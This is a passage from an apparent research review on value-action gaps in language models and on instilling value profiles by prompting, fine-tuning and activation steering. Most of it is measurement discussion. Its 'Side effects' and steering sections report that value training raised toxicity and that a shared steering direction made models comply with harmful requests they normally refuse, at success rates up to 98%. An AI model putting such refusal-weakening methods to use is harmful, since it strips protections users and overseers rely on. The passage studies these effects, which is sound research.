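*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values models state with the actions they choose. It covers 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 contexts, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics such as health, work and religion. For each value and context, the researchers generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in total. Seven models first stated how far they agreed with the value, then separately chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged each answer over eight versions of the prompt.

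The statement and the action disagreed in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. The gap looks much larger on the team's main measure, an F1 score that treats rejecting a value as the result to detect. The score therefore leaves out the many cases in which a model both agrees with a value and acts on it. The table compares the models with the highest and lowest F1. The chance figures are approximations calculated from the published results.

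| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value, chose the action against it | 415 | 36 |
| Rejected the value, chose the action for it | 729 | 1,385 |
| All mismatches | 15.5% | 19.2% |
| Mismatches expected by chance | 29% | 22% |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o-mini's answers about values conflicted with its chosen actions about half as often as expected by chance. GPT-3.5 did hardly better than chance because it chose the action that supported the value in about 97% of cases, including most of those in which it had rejected the value.

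Some mismatches may come from the actions themselves. In one example about work in India, a model that had rejected social power chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks effectively and keeping to deadlines. A model could choose this action because it describes competent management. People with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions correct, so incorrect actions could account for part of the gap.

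Shen and colleagues also report that several models had lower F1 scores for African and Asian countries. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. F1 depends on how often a model rejects values, so the difference may partly reflect fewer rejections rather than less consistent behaviour.

Other evidence shows a weaker relation. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) pairs each of its questions about values with ten scenarios, which include actions for the two opposing positions. In one scenario, a character either prepares a room at home for a relative or suggests assisted living nearby. The models rated each action separately, and the study correlated these ratings with the probabilities the models gave to the two positions. According to Didenko and colleagues, the correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and several were negative or not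 significant. The questions come from the World Values Survey, so the result may not carry over to Schwartz's questionnaires.

*What's the Most Important Value?* (Liu, Liu and Yu, 2025) investigates models' value priorities through their decisions in social scenarios. Such decisions show which value a model favors when two conflict. Shen and colleagues instead offer a model actions for and against one value at a time, so it can support all 56 values without ranking them.

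### How well values predict behaviour in people

People also act against their stated values. Shen and colleagues take the term "value–action gap" from social and environmental psychology, where researchers have studied, for example, why students who favour recycling do not always recycle. A model's questionnaire answers should therefore predict its behaviour about as well as a person's answers predict theirs.

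Value Portrait allows a comparison with people, who answered the PVQ-21 and rated the same replies that the models were given. Only 286 of the 5,200 correlations between their PVQ-21 scores and their ratings were at least 0.3. Most pairs of values and replies have no reason to be related, but even a correlation of 0.3 means that the value accounts for just 9% of the variance in people's ratings.

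Song and colleagues checked that the links between values and replies held for people who had not helped to establish them. These participants gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles (*p* = .001). The values linked to the replies accounted for 8.4% of the variance in the replies' average ratings, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. For the models' reply probabilities, the share was 2.0% to 7.0%, with about 4% expected by chance. Values thus had a small but detectable effect on people's ratings, but the team could not detect an effect on the models' probabilities. However, people rated the replies, while the models' scores came from the probability of generating them, so it remains unclear how well people's questionnaires would predict the replies they write themselves.

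Unreliable measures also weaken the relation between values and behaviour:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behaviour measure).

The PVQ-40 has a mean reliability of 0.64 in people. If a measure based on a few actions has a reliability of 0.40, a perfect relation between the two would produce an observed correlation of only 0.51. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25.

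Human studies usually test whether people who value benevolence more than others also help more. The comparisons based on STONIC and reply probabilities instead look at the order of ten values within one model. A model could rank conformity low on the PVQ and high in its advice, yet still score higher on conformity than other models on both measures. The donation task of Kovač and colleagues is closer to the human studies because it compared characters played by one model. Its correlations were below 0.3.

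### A poor instrument or no single profile

The mismatches may mean that a model has stable priorities that the questionnaire measures badly, or that it has different priorities in different tasks. If the questionnaire is the problem, other measures should agree with one another more than with the questionnaire. This is the case in STONIC, where free answers match ratings and choices better than they match the PVQ-40. The larger models' closer agreement with their reply probabilities also suggests that there is something consistent to measure.

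But those other measures use the same situations and the same scorer, which could make them agree even if the model had no stable priorities. The reply probabilities, which use another method, don't match the questionnaire or show a consistent preference for particular values. The leading value in STONIC's free answers also varies between collections: it is security for AI risks, conformity for everyday dilemmas and benevolence for Value Portrait. The model could still have stable values despite this variation, because a person with stable values would also write more about safety when asked about AI risks.

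The evidence best supports a limited version of each view. A questionnaire is a poor guide to what a model will write, partly because it is easy to tell what its items measure. The models' ratings and choices show some stable preferences between particular responses, but these do not yet form a single value profile. STONIC's free answers could be a better test if a more accurate scorer labelled them. If the models that express the value of security more than others in answers about AI risks also do so in everyday dilemmas, then the models have stable differences in values that the questionnaire may have missed. If the models' ranking changes from one collection to the next, a better questionnaire would not help.

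## Giving a model a chosen value profile by prompt or fine-tuning

Some researchers choose a value profile and then try to make a model follow it. A social scientist might want simulated respondents who resemble the voters of one country, and a company might want an assistant that shares its user's priorities. Both would start from a target, usually ten scores from 1 to 6, one for each basic value. The model should fill in a questionnaire, give advice and make choices as a person with those scores would.

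The usual measure of success is the squared distance from the target. If *t*(*v*) is the target score for value *v* and *s*(*v*) is the model's score, then

error = average over the ten values of ((*s*(*v*) − *t*(*v*)) / 5)².

Dividing by 5, the length of the scale, keeps the error between 0 and 1. An error of 0.04 means the model is typically one point off. Zhang and colleagues, who shifted two small models' scores by prompting and training, regard a model's values as a distribution, but this measure ignores variation between runs.

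The two main ways to give a model a chosen value profile are to describe the profile in the prompt and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on answers that fit the profile. A third method, activation steering, changes the model's internal states while it runs. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning for 15 values that an assistant might express, such as empathy, honesty and creativity, instead of Schwartz's ten. To fine-tune a model, they used pairs of answers in which only one expressed the chosen value, and trained the model to prefer that one. The models then responded to 6,360 requests about political issues. The table shows how often the responses expressed the chosen value, averaged over the 15 values.

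| Model | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on example answers | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

Training had some effect on base models, but the prompt had none. For the other models, a sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect than training alone, and combining the two worked best everywhere. Heavier training might have changed this, because Arora and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

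### Training on arguments and ratings

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) wrote in *From Values to Opinions* that they knew of no earlier attempt to give a language model a full set of human values. They used the PVQ answers of 54,763 people in the European Social Survey, whom they grouped into 100 clusters with similar values. The average profile of each cluster and of each of 28 countries served as a target. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, for each of the 128 targets.

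The training material came from the 2023 ValueEval arguments, which carry labels for the values they express. Suppose that the target is 5.2 for security and 2.4 for conformity, and that an argument for a night-time curfew has both labels. The model practised two tasks:

1. **Generating arguments.** The lowest target score among the argument's values decides whether the person would make the argument. Here it is 2.4, below the team's threshold of 3, so the model learns to write "I would not say", followed by the argument.
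2. **Rating arguments.** The model learns to rate how much the argument is like it, using the six answers of the PVQ. For security, the correct answer is 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in 20%, which averages 5.2.

Both tasks use cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the correct answer.

Because people rate most values above 3, the first task teaches a model with a typical human profile to endorse most arguments, including ones on opposite sides of an issue. This may be why training on that task alone hardly improved the questionnaire scores (an error of 0.182, against 0.189 for prompting).

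The table compares models trained on both tasks with models that had the ten scores and the values' definitions in the prompt.

| Test | Standard of comparison | LLaMA, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted | LLaMA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | The target profile | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| 500 everyday situations | The target profile | 0.073 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| 123 survey questions on politics, trust and well-being | The group's real answers | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.099 |

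### Checking a profile with the questionnaire that defined it

Training cut the error on the PVQ by 82%, but this check is circular because the targets came from a PVQ and the second training task used its answer scale. A model can pass by learning one number for each of the ten values and repeating it when a question seems to be about that value. On the everyday situations, where repeating numbers does not help, training cut the error by only 3%.

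The test with everyday situations is also partly circular. Kang and colleagues gave the model 50 situations for each value and counted how often it acted in line with that value. They compared this share with the target score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A target of 4 for security becomes 0.6, so the model should favour security in 60% of the situations. No one checked whether people who score 4 on security favour it that often.

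The errors are also hard to judge because every baseline model received the profile. For the one target that Kang and colleagues print as an example, a model that followed each value exactly half of the time would have an error of 0.033, less than half the trained models' average of 0.071. An average answer of 3.5 for every value on the PVQ would give the same error, which is about as good as the trained models' average on the questionnaire.

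The example's scores are also in almost the reverse of the usual human order, with the lowest for benevolence and self-direction (both 2.1) and the highest for tradition (4.2). The European Social Survey gives lower numbers to stronger agreement, and the team may have forgotten to reverse them, though one cluster is weak evidence of that. If they did forget, the models learned roughly the opposite of each group's values and still predicted the group's opinions better than the prompted models did.

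The opinion test is the least circular of the three, because its answers come from real people and concern other topics. Training reduced the error by 28%, and the rating task alone achieved the same average. However, LLaMA 7B is a base model, and the training also taught it to answer questions with a number. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving each group's questions to a model trained on a different group's profile. If the error stayed as low, the profile would have contributed nothing.

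The scorer can also make the evaluation circular. Arora and colleagues used the same Mistral model to select the training answers and to detect values in the results, so a trained model could score well by imitating whatever the scorer wrongly labels as empathy. Human checkers found the intended value in 77% of the selected answers on average, but in only 38% of those selected for empathy. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) recommends independent evaluators and alternative lists of values for such checks, because a model's advice may not follow the desirable values it states.

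### Prompting for one value at a time

*Teaching Values to Machines*, by Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, uses studies of people as its standard. As in value anchoring, each prompt names one dominant value instead of giving ten scores, for example "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", and then adds a definition. Seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3 235B, answered every question 100 times under each prompt.

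The team first asked the models to agree or disagree with statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality. Models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values gave more conservative political answers than those given other prompts, as people with these values do. The patterns were less consistent when the prompt named a value without defining it.

Human studies report correlations across many people, so the team combined answers from different prompts into simulated populations. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) reported that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. In the most successful population, 53% of the answers therefore came from the model without a value prompt, and the rest came from the ten value prompts in proportion to how often each value dominates in people.

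For the PVQ-40, the team compared each population's map of the ten values with the human map. They measured similarity as 1 minus the sum of squared distances after rotation, as Rozen and colleagues did for value anchoring. Similarity ranged from 0.77 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.88 for Llama 3 70B. The average was 0.83, compared with 0.79 when all ten prompts had equal weight. Like the circle under value anchoring, this shows that the models' answers reflect how the values relate.

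The more informative part of the study compares links between values and behaviour. The team calculated the correlation *r*(*v*, *b*) between each value *v* and each behaviour *b* in the simulated population, and took the corresponding human correlations from published studies. Then

agreement = correlation of *r*(*v*, *b*) in the model with *r*(*v*, *b*) in people, over all pairs of values and behaviours.

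| Test | What the model answers | Mean agreement | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels, or give them up so that a partner and a charity receive 15 each | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | How often it did each of 85 things in the past year | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | 60 items on five personality traits | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
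| Donation causes | How likely it is to give to each of nine kinds of cause | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Prosocialness Scale | 16 items on helping, sharing and caring | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

Qwen3 235B came closest to people, averaging 0.68 over the five tests, and Llama 3 8B was furthest away at 0.46. These figures measure the pattern of the links but not their strength.

| Value | Correlation with donations to environmental groups, people | Same correlation, model |
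|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Security | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Power | −0.20 | −0.60 |

The agreement is a perfect 1, but universalism accounts for 9% of the variation in people's donations and 81% in the model's. A population of such models would exaggerate the link between values and behavior. Simulated people who care about nature would nearly always give to environmental groups, and the others rarely would. Simulating a survey or an experiment also requires matching the strength of the links found in people.

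Some of the comparisons also rest on little data. The Prosocialness Scale gives one total score, so there is only one correlation per value to compare, ten in all. With so few, agreement has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and no model reached that. The team still reports significant agreement for six of the seven models, because its test resampled only the models' answers. In the charity game, the human correlations come from 46 business students in Israel and could easily be off by 0.15.

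Since the human figures come from other studies, the comparison avoids the main circularity of the PVQ check. But some of the prompts overlap with the content of the tests. The benevolence prompt includes being helpful, and the Prosocialness Scale has items about helping. The universalism prompt includes protecting the environment, which is also one of the donation causes. All five tests also use self-reports or hypothetical choices, and a model loses no real money when it gives away 15 shekels.

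Another experiment gave the models a completed PVQ instead of the description, which is closer to giving them a full profile. Average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Agreement rose slightly for GPT-OSS 120B, from 0.66 to 0.68, but fell from 0.56 to 0.17 for Qwen3 235B. Evidently, only some of the models can infer how a person would behave from a list of ratings.

### Profiles inferred from conversation

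A target can also come from what a person writes. Yun, Su and Wang (2026, *AI and My Values*) recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through personal and professional contacts. The participants chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions were to hold a friendly conversation and did not mention values. The participants also filled in the PVQ-RR.

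A model then answered all 57 items as each participant would, using only the chat history. Its value scores agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Chat models also tend to score high on self-direction and low on tradition when they answer for themselves, so the model may have filled gaps in the conversations with its own defaults. It may also have underestimated tradition because young people say little about religion or family customs in casual chat. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's.

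In another test, the model answered five questions as if it were the participant: one about wealth, one about community and individual freedom, and three that participants had written to vet potential friends. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing what the model had based it on.

| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
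|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| PVQ-RR scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random persona | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Persona with opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

This design avoids the circularity because participants judged whole answers, and the random and opposite personas provided a comparison. Giving the model nineteen numbers raised the average rating by about one point over the random persona. Adding the chat history raised it by only another 0.2 points, roughly one standard error if all the ratings were independent. However, participants judged whether an answer sounded like them, so they may accept a well-written answer that they would not have given, a risk that Yun and colleagues acknowledge.

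By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and seven agreed that AI systems can have them. Seventeen worried about companies building such profiles. One participant said that Day seemed like a person but "was taking notes" in the background.

### Side effects

A model with a chosen profile may also become less safe. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied Kang and colleagues' training method to Llama 2 7B with 154 profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with one value or one higher-order group set to 6 and everything else set to 1. The other 140 came from the European respondents closest to those extremes.

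The models completed 3,000 sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic text, ten times each, and 17,700 openings about people from groups that are often disparaged. The first column of figures shows how often at least one of the ten completions was toxic, and the second shows how often a completion was negative about the group.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxic | Negative about a group |
|---|---|---|
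| No further training | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a profile (mean of 154 models) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 17.6% | 22.4% |

The rise in toxicity seems specific to the value training, since none of the four control datasets had a similar effect. The arguments themselves contained almost no toxic language. Negative completions about groups, however, became more common after every kind of training, and were most common after training on summaries. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's safety.

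Choi and colleagues then sent the 154 models harmful requests and used regression to test which values were associated with which kinds of harmful answer.

| Value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
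| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | – | Financial advice |

The team explains many of these links by citing research on people, which has found, for example, that hedonism is associated with delinquency. Other links probably come from the arguments used for training. Those labelled with power are often arguments for preventing violence, which would explain why the models trained on power gave fewer violent answers. The link between universalism and deception has no obvious explanation. With ten values and 25 categories of harm, about 12 of the 250 possible links would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

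The team told the models to disregard a value to see how much it matters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Harm and linked value | Original Llama 2 | Value-trained models | Told to disregard the value | Told to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, self-direction | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.45 | 2.87 |
| Deception, universalism | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.69 | 2.91 |
| Political campaigning, universalism | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.65 | 2.87 |

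Telling the models to disregard the linked value reduced harmfulness by 0.7 to 1.7 points, more than telling them to be safe did. But the team did not test whether telling them to disregard an unrelated value would also make them more cautious. In three newer models without value training, disregarding the linked value reduced harmfulness by at most about 0.5 points, and the safety instruction usually worked better.

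The value-trained models were also slightly less harmful than the original on all three kinds of request. But the original already complied with most of these requests, so value training had few refusals to remove. The results therefore do not show how much safety a current chat model would lose.

Arora and colleagues included instruction-tuned models, which refuse harmful requests. Combining training and prompting for empathy, honesty or legality made refusals more common, while doing so for deception or violence made them rarer. Creativity reduced refusals more than deception or violence did. All 15 values also made the models express more empathy and validate users more, even values such as legality and privacy that have little to do with either.

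## Finding and changing values inside the model

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, whereas prompting and fine-tuning influence the model through text it reads or learns from. Researchers look for a pattern in those numbers that goes with one human value, then add that pattern as the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals, so they work with open models, most of them small.

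### A direction for one value

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer of the model updates. In Qwen2.5 7B the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers assume that a concept such as security corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and that moving a state along the direction makes the concept more prominent. The simplest way to find the direction has four steps:

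1. Collect texts that express the value and texts that oppose it or leave it out.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its internal states at one layer.
3. Average the states over the tokens of each text, then over the texts in each group.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

In symbols,

*v* = mean state for texts that express the value − mean state for the other texts.

To steer the model, a researcher replaces the state *a* at each token with

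*a*\* = *a* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. If states had only three numbers and the two averages were (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1.4), the direction would be (1.5, 0, −0.4). With α = 2, steering would add 3.0 to the first number, leave the second alone and take 0.8 from the third. The later layers then calculate the probabilities of the next token from the shifted state, so words that suit the value become more likely. If α is too large, the text breaks down.

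Another way is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of states apart. It calculates

*P*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)),

the probability that a state comes from a text that expresses the value. The learned weights *w* point in the direction in which this probability rises fastest, so *w* divided by its length serves as the value's direction.

Both methods pick up any differences between the two groups of texts, including irrelevant ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, first asked GPT-4o to write sentences for and against security. The sentences in favour often contained "digital", "online" and "financial", and the others rarely did. Of the 25 most frequent words in each group, 22 were missing from the other group's list. A direction computed from these texts would partly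 represent computers and money. The team therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each supporting sentence to express the opposite value in the same setting and with similar grammar, which reduced the number of unshared words from 22 to eight.

To check the result, they looked up which tokens each direction makes more likely in Llama 3 8B. The list for hedonism includes "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet". The list for security includes "diligence" and "awareness" but also "Installing", so the direction may still carry some of the word's computing sense. The list for power includes "politician" among mostly unrelated fragments.

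### ConVA and its gate

Jin and colleagues call their method ConVA, for controlled value vector activation. It adds a different amount of the direction at each token, just enough for the classifier to reach a chosen probability *P*₀. A second model, the gate, reads the user's question first and gives a score *g* for how much the question concerns the value. If *g* is above a threshold *g*₀ and the state's probability is still below *P*₀, ConVA adds

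ε = (ln(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *w*·*a* − *b*) / |*w*|

times the direction, where |*w*| is the length of *w*. Otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose that *w*·*a* + *b* is −1, which means a probability of 27%, that |*w*| is 2 and that *P*₀ is 90%. The logarithm is then 2.2, and ε is (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6. The team applies this at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, apart from the last five, where steering tends to damage the wording.

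The test used 100 questions for each of the ten basic values, such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal celebrations. Three people judged whether Llama 2 7B's answers put the value first and whether they were fluent, and the table shows the average of their judgments. The prompt told the model that it had a high level of the value, and the fixed addition used a difference of averages.

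| | Prompt | Fixed addition | ConVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer puts the value first | 38% | 49% | 83% |
| Answer is fluent | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Llama 2 often replied to such questions with a list of pros and cons, which counted as a failure. Some of ConVA's advantage may therefore come from making the model take a side. Still, ConVA worked about equally well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value, so the added direction can override an instruction. Of the values tested, ConVA was least successful for power. Jin and colleagues report that it also had the highest success rates for most values in newer models, including versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters.

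Steering can lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In four subjects unrelated to the ten values, Llama 2 scored 47.6% without steering, 45.5% with ConVA and 27.2% with ConVA but no gate. The last score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gate preserved accuracy only by switching steering off. On a question that does open the gate, such as whether a medicine is safe, the model might answer fluently and with the right value but get the facts wrong, and fluency ratings would not reveal the error.

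The gate is a detector trained on the ValueEval arguments, and such detectors make many errors on single sentences. If it misses a question, the model isn't steered. A false alarm may make a factual answer worse, which probably explains the two points ConVA lost with the gate on.

### Value neurons

A direction involves every number in the model's internal state. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller parts of the model, individual neurons, that matter to a value. A neuron here is one unit within a layer. It adds a fixed vector to the internal state, scaled by how active it is.

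The team worked with the four higher-order values. For each, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of a person who holds the value and of a person who holds its opposite. The model read a description, with an instruction to immerse itself in it, and answered a question about an everyday dilemma. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

δ = share of prompts for the value in which the neuron is active − the same share for the opposite.

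A neuron counts as positive for the value if δ is at least 3 percentage points and as negative if δ is −3 points or lower. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons passed either threshold, and most of those were in the middle layers.

To strengthen a value, the team multiplied the activity of its positive neurons by 1 + γδ and set any positive activity of its negative neurons to zero. To weaken the value, they swapped the two groups. With γ = 2, as in the main tests, a neuron with a δ of 6 points becomes only 12% more active, while neurons in the other group lose all their positive activity. This zeroing may therefore cause much of the effect, although scores also rose with γ, which affects only the amplified neurons.

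A language model then rated how strongly the answers expressed the value, on a scale of 1 to 5. The team scored answers to the PVQ-40 the same way, so those scores are not the questionnaire's usual ratings from 1 to 6. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Higher-order value | Dilemmas, strengthened | Dilemmas, weakened | PVQ-40, strengthened | PVQ-40, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 4.55 | 2.23 |
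| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 4.48 | 2.38 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 4.02 | 1.91 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 3.95 | 1.23 |

The edits worked for all four values and moved self-enhancement the furthest. Three other models gave similar results, and editing the same number of random neurons changed little. The tables list no scores for the unedited models, so they show the gap between the two edits but not how far each one moved the scores. Su and colleagues did not test the ten basic values separately, and they acknowledge that their evaluation ignores coherence, factual accuracy and reasoning.

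They also compared their method with other ways of choosing neurons. One of these, designed to find neurons for particular tasks, produced over 80% of the range between strengthening and weakening on the dilemmas. Unless the two methods select mostly the same neurons, a model has many neurons that can change how strongly it expresses a value, so successful steering does not show that the value resides in one particular set.

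### Values with and without an instruction

Su and colleagues found their neurons while the model was playing a described person, but a model may express a value differently when nobody has asked it to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tests this by calculating an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction for each basic value. Three small models answered 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, first without a system prompt (for the intrinsic direction) and then with one that told the model to hold the value (for the prompted direction). GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into two groups by how strongly they expressed the value. The team then calculated each direction as the difference between the model's average internal states for the two groups.

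The two directions partly overlap, with a positive cosine similarity in every layer. Random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.03, so even a moderate overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. To see what each direction contributes alone, the team removed the part of it that lies along the other. This shortened the prompted directions by 32% to 73%.

The table shows how much steering raised the PVQ score of the target value in Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over five languages. In the free-form version, the model answered in words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10.

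| Direction | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted direction steers more strongly on the questionnaire but hardly more in free-form answers. The English questionnaire figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose which layer to steer based on the effect on the PVQ. The scores are also uncentred, so part of the increase could come from the model agreeing more with all items.

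The prompted direction's lead also does not hold for every model and strength. The next table gives the questionnaire results for the other two models, with five-language averages calculated from the published scores.

| Model and strength | Intrinsic, English | Prompted, English | Intrinsic, five languages | Prompted, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, α = 2 | +1.22 | +1.73 | +1.10 | +1.40 |
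| Llama 3.1 8B, α = 4 | +1.54 | +1.02 | +0.70 | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, α = 2 | +0.80 | +0.65 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, α = 4 | +0.23 | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.82 |

A negative number means that adding the direction for a value lowered the score for that value. This happened mostly in the smallest model, and stronger steering made it worse. In Llama, doubling the strength removed most of the prompted direction's effect. A direction that works in English at one strength can therefore fail in another language or at another strength.

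Intrinsic steering gave slightly more varied text than prompted steering. In Qwen2.5 7B's English answers to dilemmas, 36.2% of two-word sequences were unique with intrinsic steering, compared with 34.2% with prompted steering. When steered towards achievement, the model often wrote "work" and "project" under intrinsic steering, and "achievement" and "goals" under prompted steering.

Subtracting each value's intrinsic direction from its prompted direction leaves ten differences that resemble one another (average cosine similarity 0.48). Adding their average raised a value's score when the model was prompted to hold that value and lowered it when the model was prompted not to. It also made models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse, with success rates of up to 98% when each request had several attempts. This shared component seems to control how strongly the model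 follows the prompt and to have little to do with any particular value. A company that steers a model with prompted directions could therefore weaken its refusals as a side effect.

### Effects on other values

On Schwartz's circle, a push towards benevolence should also strengthen universalism and weaken power and achievement. Comparing the values' directions inside the model is one way to test this. In Llama 2, Jin and colleagues found that values in the same higher-order group have similar directions, but so do some opposites, such as security and self-direction. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, the part shared by a value's intrinsic and prompted directions roughly follows the circle. A two-dimensional map of these ten shared parts captured 72.5% of their variation and placed related values near one another.

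Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, measured the match. They used 20 values, the 19 refined ones and an added "universalism: objectivity", and spaced them evenly around the circle, 18° apart. For two values that are *k* steps apart, they expect a similarity of

cos(*k* · 18°),

the same rule that links angles to correlations on a perfect circle of values. Before the comparison, they subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one to remove what all of them share, as Pellert and colleagues did with the PVQ items.

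The table gives the rank correlation between the expected and the observed similarities in Qwen3.5 9B. Some methods derive the direction from the difference between internal states, as described above. Others search for any vector that makes the answer that expresses the value more likely.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Difference between states | 0.51 | 0.33 |
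| CAA | Difference between states | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Difference between states | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Difference between states | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Search for an effective vector | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Search for an effective vector | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Search for an effective vector | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Unsteered states | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Only the directions derived from differences between states follow Schwartz's circle of values, and even the best match is moderate. The published significance levels (*p* below 10⁻¹³ for the best method) overstate the certainty because their calculation assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent, although all of them come from 20 directions.

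The texts may explain some of the match. Most came from arguments that can have several value labels, and neighbouring values probably share more arguments than opposing values do. When the team favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained.

Larger models within a family matched the circle better, and instruction tuning weakened the match for every method. So a base model that cannot fill in a questionnaire can still represent how values relate. This fits the finding that much of the circle is present in the wording of the PVQ.

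Abootorabi and colleagues then tested the effect on behaviour by steering the model towards one value and measuring the change in how often it chose answers expressing each of the other 19 values over neutral answers. When they used directions computed from differences between states, the changes followed Schwartz's circle, and the model chose neighbouring values more often and opposing values less often. The other methods strengthened the target value about as well, but the changes in the other values had almost no relation to the circle.

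However, the team first subtracted each value's average effect as a source and as a target, so the gains and losses are relative. Suppose that steering towards benevolence raises the choice of universalism by 12 points, security by 6 and power by 3. Subtracting the average of 7 gives +5, −1 and −4. Power now counts as a loss, even though the model chose it more often than before. A rise across all values is plausible because the alternative answer was always neutral. The experiment therefore supports the order the circle predicts, but does not show whether steering towards a value weakens its opposites.

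The human pattern of values may also be the wrong guide to the side effects of steering a model. Abootorabi and colleagues describe a study in which Yipeng Kang and colleagues (2025) used role-play questionnaires and changes to internal features to work out which values influence which others inside a model. The resulting network differed from the human one, and using it to choose what to steer produced fewer side effects.

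Side effects matter more when the target is a full value profile, which requires steering along several directions at once. *VIAS* (2026), on steering models towards an organisation's values, notes that simply adding directions can make them interfere with one another or spoil the text. It also cites evidence that steering effects vary widely between inputs and can disappear after small changes to a prompt. Jin and colleagues' first attempts at combining values suggested that giving each value its intended weight is hard.

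### Whether the direction produces ordinary answers

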